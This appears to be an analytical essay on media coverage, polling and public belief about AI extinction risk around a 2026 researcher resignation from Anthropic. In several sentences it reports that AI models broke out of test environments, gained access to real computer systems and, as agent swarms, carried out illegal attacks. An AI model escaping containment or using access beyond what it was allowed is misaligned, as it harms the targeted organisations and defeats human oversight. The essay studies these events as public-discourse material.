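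Opinions about AI risk so far line up only loosely with party, less closely than they should if they had become badges of political identity. Between 2022 and 2024, articles about AI's harms mentioned existential threats slightly more often in right-leaning outlets than in left-leaning ones, yet in 2026 a Republican president rejected the threat. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wants to ban superintelligence, and Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, mock the "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" that unite him with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Left-wing magazines also disagreed with one another. On the same day that Lennard called the warnings a distraction, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation.

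### Expectations that act in the present

Besides attracting attention, a claim about the future can change the present long before anyone can check it. Sociologists of technology study these effects in an approach called the sociology of expectations. A company that promises a revolutionary machine can raise money and hire talented people. Its competitors have to respond, and governments begin to treat the field as important.

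The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in a request for money before it named any working technology. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a summer project held at Dartmouth in 1956, as Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*. Bender argues that people have used the idea ever since to decide where resources go. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that AI has attracted a large share of investment although many descriptions of what it can do lack empirical proof.

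Warnings attract money and political support in much the same way. Donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where charity does the most good, have given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI safety, according to Freethink, and Sanders has promised a bill to pause AI development. Warnings may even have drawn staff to the AI companies. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, as saying that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg credits Yudkowsky, the most famous opponent of building superintelligence, for his decision to work on artificial general intelligence.

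The sociology of expectations is about what happens after people make a claim, whereas the marketing charge is about why they make it, so applying the sociology doesn't mean accusing anyone of bad faith. A sincere warning and a cynical one attract the same donations if donors can't tell them apart. The approach applies equally to sceptics, because someone who expects AI to be harmless gives investors a reason to buy and governments a reason to wait.

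People can act on a claim without believing it is probably true. Suppose an investor gives a million dollars each to ten start-ups with extravagant plans. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $30 million. The investor has tripled the money, although each plan had only a one-in-ten chance of working. Talking Points Memo closely links this reasoning to the habit of attaching probabilities to extinction. A donor who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reason similarly and pay for research to prevent it. In both cases, extreme claims attract money because the stakes are large enough to make up for the low probability. A forecast of moderate change attracts less, even if it is much more likely to be right.

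The theory explains success too easily. Almost any popular claim about the future will have attracted money or staff, and those that attracted neither are easy to overlook. The theory is most useful for explaining why promises and warnings about AI have grown together, since both depend on the belief that the technology will be powerful.

### September 2026

On September 6, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay saying the company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Financial Express mentions the essay only as background to what came next.

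On the evening of September 8, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, but he also said he was optimistic that companies could coordinate and suggested that they might need a temporary ban on improving their models. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the first night's audience at more than 100 million people, but a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views.

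Hubinger then publicly supported Coxon. Besides his estimate, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios reports that this made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger was harder to dismiss than a single disillusioned employee because he still worked for the company and led the team working on the problem. Many people nevertheless explained his post as a public relations blunder or as marketing before Anthropic sold shares. His estimate was hardly new, since Hinton had given 10–20% in 2024.

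Within about a day of resigning, Coxon appeared on NBC, CNN and Fox News, as Ámbito's *El exinvestigador de Anthropic advirtió* reports. He was more careful in these interviews than in the most quoted lines of his thread. He told NBC that current models pose a minimal risk and that he worried about how quickly they might improve. The caveat reached a mass audience through the celebrity news site TMZ, whose *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) opens with the reassurance that readers don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. But he also gave broadcasters more memorable images. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* quotes his comment that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from the film *Terminator*.

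Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12. Altman and Musk supported it that weekend, and Amodei told Cooper, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." By then the story had grown from one researcher's resignation into a dispute involving the heads of three leading AI companies, so journalists would have had to cover it even if they had found Coxon unconvincing.

The counter-reaction came on Monday with Trump's "hoax" posts. Critics of the industry also replied. Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. The accusation was itself an exaggeration, because widely read reports included Coxon's statement that current systems were not a threat to civilisation. Bender and her co-authors recommended books, articles and podcasts to anxious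 readers and described the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as "thin" or even "nonexistent".

Big Technology concluded that only two opinions were being heard: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that saying so is just marketing. Both are short, dramatic and easy to attribute to a villain. The opinions in between need more explaining. Marcus, for instance, thought Coxon was exaggerating how soon the danger would come but found the account of how people inside the companies think plausible and disturbing.

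This conclusion rests on impression rather than a count, and some evidence points against it. Коммерсантъ's review of the world's press, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, found that commentators did not question whether the problem existed, though some thought business leaders had selfish reasons for stoking alarm. A columnist in the London Times expressed both views, noting the executives' obvious self-interest but still worrying that scientists understand less and less of what their machines are doing.

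Bender's own position shows how hard it is to escape the two opinions. She complains that nobody looks for a middle position, but when El Español asked whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she answered yes. She has much more to say about labour, language and power, but an editor who wants someone to say it is all marketing could easily quote only that answer.

### Had AI changed, or only the coverage?

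A simpler explanation for the alarm is that people had more to worry about. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. AI had also become much more autonomous within a year and was speeding up AI research. Comparing the warnings of September 2026 with earlier ones helps separate this explanation from the others.

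| Year | Warning | Who gave it | What AI had recently done | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | A philosopher | Little that the public could see as a step towards superintelligence | A wider and more respectable readership |
| 2023 | The pause letter and the statement on extinction | Company heads and leading researchers | ChatGPT and GPT-4 had amazed the public | A Time cover and summits, but no pause |
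| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Campaigners outside the companies | Chatbots were in daily use | Reviews and debate |
| 2026 | Coxon's thread and Hubinger's estimate | People working at a leading company, or just leaving it | Models had broken into real systems | Over 100 million views in about a day, company leaders' calls to slow down, and a reply from the president |

Readers presumably liked bad news as much in 2014 as in 2026, and a percentage was just as easy to quote. These habits explain why an alarming story does better than a calm one in any given year, but they can't by themselves explain why 2026 was different. If they multiply an alarming story's audience by five in both years, and public interest in the subject grows sixfold, the audience grows sixfold because of the added interest alone.

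Coxon and Hubinger may have drawn more attention because they knew the laboratories from within, unlike Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But the signatories of 2023 also included insiders, among them the heads of the leading companies. Leike's resignation is a better comparison because he was more senior than Coxon, gave a similar reason for leaving a similar company, and used the same platform. The most obvious difference is what AI systems had done between the two resignations. This one comparison can't settle the matter, since Leike's post had no equivalent of Hubinger's estimate to support it, and no laboratory was about to sell shares to the public in 2024.

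Some commentators said events had changed their minds. The press review in Коммерсантъ quotes a writer for the German magazine Der Spiegel who would probably have called the warnings "PR through fear" six months earlier, but now took them seriously because swarms of AI agents had carried out uncontrolled and illegal attacks. Coxon also thought such incidents had made agreements between American laboratories more achievable.

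However, the events explanation doesn't fit the timing well. The security incidents became public in the summer and, according to Fortune, "caused a stir", but the great alarm began only when Coxon resigned in September. He didn't reveal a new incident. In an interview described in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what would happen as the pressure grew. Many people learned from him that the builders of AI were frightened. Anyone who had followed the subject already knew this, but it took a personal story on a large platform for everyone else to hear it.

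A viral warning also came before the summer incidents. *Gândirea apocaliptică*, Antena 3's Romanian version of a New York Times essay, says that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening" about six months before Coxon. Shumer's piece compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic. *Gândirea apocaliptică* places AI in a series of panics, including climate change and Covid, that share a feeling of suddenly losing control. If a general mood were the main cause, alarm about AI should have risen and fallen with other anxieties, but the essay offers no evidence that it did.

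The size of an online audience is a poor guide to how much anything else has changed. Suppose that for every 100 people who see a post, 90 more see it because of what the first 100 do, and so on. A post that starts with 100 viewers will end with

100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

If the 90 rose to 99.6, the total would be 25,000, or 25 times as many. A fairly small increase in people's readiness to pass on a warning could therefore produce a difference like the one between Leike's audience and Coxon's, and recent events could easily have caused such an increase. So the 28-fold difference doesn't mean that the danger, or even public concern about it, had grown 28-fold.

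The incidents and the progress of AI best explain why a warning could spread so widely in 2026, and why Amodei and a previously dismissive journalist took it seriously. Habits of attention better explain which parts of the warning spread. Coxon's thread forecast possible extinction, described how two companies think and proposed coordination, but the forecast became the headline. Neither explanation shows whether Hubinger's estimate is reasonable.

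Earlier fears also suggest that alarm depends on both events and media attention. Palladium dates the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years just after the First World War, when people had seen what machine guns and industrial armies could do, and many thinkers predicted that the next war would end civilisation. Fear of nuclear winter faded after the Cold War, even though the weapons still existed. Palladium attributes this partly to problems with the climate models but mostly to the media dropping the subject. If that is the usual pattern, alarm about AI should fade once journalists move on, even if the systems keep improving. If events matter more, it should return after each serious incident, whether or not anyone resigns.

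## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and what audiences believe

If attention is scarce, the attention that a warning of extinction wins may come at the expense of something else. In June 2023 the journal Nature told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* later answered. Critics of present harms such as Timnit Gebru have made the same complaint. Spelled out, the distraction argument is:

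1. People can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a large part of the attention they give to AI.
3. Without that talk, they would give this attention to present harms such as bias, surveillance, fraud and job loss.
4. Therefore talk of extinction makes people neglect present harms.

Critics seldom state premise 3, although the argument fails without it. Suppose a news programme spends ten minutes on AI, four of them on extinction. If the editor would otherwise have spent all ten on fraud and biased software, talk of extinction has taken four minutes from those subjects. They lose nothing if the four minutes would have gone to football, and they may even gain coverage if the extinction story persuades the editor to follow AI more closely.

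People who call talk of extinction a distraction are assuming an answer to whether AI could kill everyone, a question their argument doesn't address. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10% within a decade will think the subject deserves a great deal of attention, even if other subjects get less, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible will object to spending any time on it.

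Talk of extinction could distract the public, the news media or lawmakers from present harms. Researchers have tested this experimentally only among the public.

### What five headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not vary between topics.

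Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed these ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
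| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an average of three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance.

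The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates showed a rise instead, though most of these rises could be due to chance. The seventh, from May, showed a fall of 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The published June figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.18 points to a rise of about 0.40, so they are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as May's.

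The paper's title says there is no distraction, but its text reports only a lack of consistent evidence for it. Hoes is similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The results support this weaker claim.

Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This is odd, since hardly anything could have a greater impact than extinction. Some participants may have given every serious harm a high rating.

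The experiment's main limit is that its rating scale did not make participants choose between risks, so they could give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and fraud. The distraction argument is about limited resources, such as time, money and votes in a legislature. Asking people to divide $100 between two causes would test it more directly. The participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the alarm of September 2026 lasted for weeks.

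Polls from that autumn fit the experiment's results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Worry about jobs also grew during the years of loud warnings. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The share might have risen faster without the warnings, but there is no sign that people stopped worrying about jobs.

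### Editors and legislators

The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results come from an experiment on readers, so they can't show what editors print or what legislators put to a vote. It contrasts these results with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

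Premise 2 looks doubtful for news coverage in ordinary months, because articles between 2022 and 2024 mentioned societal harms about seven times as often as existential ones. September 2026 may have been different. To find out, researchers would have to check whether stories about fraud or biased software became rarer that month, and whether stories about extinction replaced them or replaced stories unrelated to AI.

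There is slight evidence from internet searches that attention to one danger can spread to others. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement appeared, and rose again in August 2025. That month the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had talked at length with a chatbot, and searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" jumped. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the second rise in "AI extinction" searches to this story. If they are right, news of a present harm made people more curious about a future one, although search data can't show whether news of a future harm also makes people more curious about present ones.

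Policymakers have continued to address present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement on extinction, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. A House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

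Some official events fit the argument better. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Defenders of this focus reply that international meetings are the natural place to discuss global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming and leave littering to local councils. The safety accord that AI company leaders signed in Washington in September 2026 does much more to address the worries of people who fear extinction than to address discrimination or redundancies. But President Trump, who arranged it, had just called those worries a hoax, so they can hardly have captured his attention in the way the argument supposes. Kayser-Bril's account of the European Union's AI Act remains the most detailed case for distraction, but it too shows a sequence of events without establishing that one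 caused another.

The most complete attempt to track attention and money is an analysis posted on an online forum in late 2023, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies on. After interest in extinction surged that spring, Google searches for most critics of AI's present harms, and for their organisations, held steady or rose. Using a statistical model, the analyst estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk lowered searches about copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, by the same amount. Most of the other estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are valid only if no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, and the analyst acknowledged that some probably did.

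Grants show a similar pattern. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, or about $114,000 a year, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or about $440,000 a year. That rules out a sudden collapse in this group's funding. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so the figures may be too early to show a slower shift.

Both works lean towards the camp that fears extinction. The forum analyst admitted to working closer to it, and one of the philosophers behind *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They concede that there are some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover, so a regulator with a small staff has to choose between the two, whereas independent audits could help with both. After Hoes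 and Gilardi's paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other in policy debates, even though they were unwilling to work together.

### Which warnings move people to act

Some campaigners who fear extinction have a different reason to talk about it less. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that such talk fails to mobilise people, who respond better to harms close to their everyday lives. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that tries to engage the public with AI risks, one for the communications agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want laws against catastrophic risks and were looking for the most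 persuasive way to get them.

A study in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, each participant saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3).

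Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower a theme's score. Much of the poor score for mental health, for example, came from a message about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker doubt reality. Better-written messages about existential risk might also have scored higher.

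A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not how well each one works. Jobs could rank first and extinction last whether the two messages would persuade 70% and 60% of people to sign a petition or 2% and 1%. The participants also only predicted what they would do. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to act.

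Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages fail. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond weakly to dangers unlike any they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The explanation based on death is especially flexible, since Proudfoot had already used it to explain belief in the singularity and Wood had used it to explain denial of the danger.

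Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for them, because campaigners won public support by describing annihilation. They answer that people who saw the TV film *The Day After* in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it implies that warnings about AI should work better once people have seen AI systems do something alarming. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Following the news isn't the same as joining a campaign, but showing people an anonymous sentence in a survey is a poor test of how they would respond to a warning from someone who has just left an AI laboratory.

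In their own plan, they assume that present and future dangers don't compete. Outrage over chatbots and children could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability for harm, which would also restrain more dangerous systems. They accept that the outrage might produce only age limits. If the plan worked, talk of present harms would help the people who fear extinction, which is the reverse of the distraction argument.

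### Seven answers to nearly the same question

Journalists often quote polls to show that fear of extinction is spreading. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, during the alarm. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These total 63%, which Common Dreams presented as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Landymore (2026) used a stronger word in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the figure describes judgements of risk, and someone who sees a moderate risk need not be terrified. Without the moderate answers, it would be 37%.

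Other pollsters worded their questions differently. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports 2023 results from an academic survey, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Two more polls followed the September alarm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes the other, which was for ABC News and the Washington Post. The table lists these polls in order with Politico's poll and one by Yahoo and YouGov.

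| Date | Poll | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Academic survey | Agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Believe AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Think it likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
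| September 2026 | Politico | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos | See a high risk of human extinction because of AI | 33% |

If these figures were treated as one series, fear would appear to have halved between October 2025 and June 2026, nearly tripled by September and halved again in October. A writer could make fear seem to be rising by quoting 53%, 63% and 73%, or falling by starting with the 75% from 2023 and ending with 33%.

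The wording of the questions explains much of the variation between these polls. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction would deny that extinction is likely. Given the stakes, she might call the risk moderate, though not high. She would agree that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and she might well be very concerned. With the same opinion, she could count as fearful in three of these polls and as unworried in the other four.

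The word "concerned" is especially ambiguous, because it can mean that people think an event is probable or that it would be terrible. Agree-or-disagree questions cause another problem, because many respondents tend to agree whatever the statement. In the academic survey, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction and 57% that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions.

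### Questions that pollsters repeated

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different times, and Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% chose one of the top two answers. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, 43% did. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36% in a survey with matching wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. In 2025 YouGov found that concern had risen again since March.

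Fear of extinction didn't grow steadily with AI's abilities. It fell during 2024, when models were improving quickly but no warning attracted as much notice as those of spring 2023. This fits the idea that public alarm depends partly on media coverage, though a few survey results from samples of very different sizes are weak evidence.

The series also hides a political change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center found something similar with a broader question. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Pew carried out its survey in June, so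 Trump's "hoax" posts in September can't have started the division. The most extreme belief is still bipartisan, with 17% on each side in Politico's poll thinking AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Reuters and Ipsos repeated a question just before and just after the alarm began. In August 36% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, and in a poll of 1,277 people that ended on September 20, 39% did. The published margin of error was 3 percentage points. If it was the same in August, the margin for the difference between the two polls is

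3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points,

so the rise of 3 points could easily be chance. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 55% said more harm, as Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported, and at the end of September 53% did.

These two results suggest that the most widely heard warnings so far did little to change people's overall opinion of AI, at least within a few weeks. But neither question mentioned extinction, so people may have become more afraid of a catastrophe while their view of AI in everyday life stayed the same.

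### Sincere, self-interested or both

The polls also give some idea of how many people the debunkers have persuaded. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, and 26% called the warnings marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans apparently distrust these leaders but still think they believe their own warnings, a combination that the marketing argument leaves out.

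In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, the danger shown in films. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order of worries, and reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

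People also rank extinction below more familiar dangers. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause extinction. A third is still a large share for such a drastic belief.

### Fear among users

Many people who say they fear AI still use it. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were about equally worried about nuclear weapons, so the users weren't just more anxious in general. They may have worried more about AI because they were more impressed by what the tools could do. They may also have been younger, and in the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, people under 30 were more worried about AI than those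 over 60.

People can sincerely fear AI and still use it, because a frightened user has little reason to stop. Someone who cancels a $20-a-month subscription deprives Anthropic of $240 a year, about one part in 190 million of its annual revenue at the mid-2026 rate. The user would lose a useful tool and humanity would be no safer. Motorists who worry about climate change are in the same position. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them personally, so at least 7% must have held both views, which are consistent with each other.

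Political priorities are a better test than use, because a voter can have only a few. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% held the belief without ranking AI that highly, only about 2% did both. So about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority (2 / 27), compared with roughly 5% of everyone else (4 / 73), and rounding could account for the difference. In the 2023 academic survey, 72% of people agreed that the safety of AI was one of the most important issues in the world, but they could agree without ranking any other issue lower.

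One explanation is that many people give pollsters an opinion about extinction that they hardly hold outside the interview. Another is that they believe it but think nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Jain's poll ended in early June 2026, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before company leaders called for a slowdown. If voters ranked AI low because they felt helpless, those calls should have moved it up their lists, and repeating the question would show whether they did.
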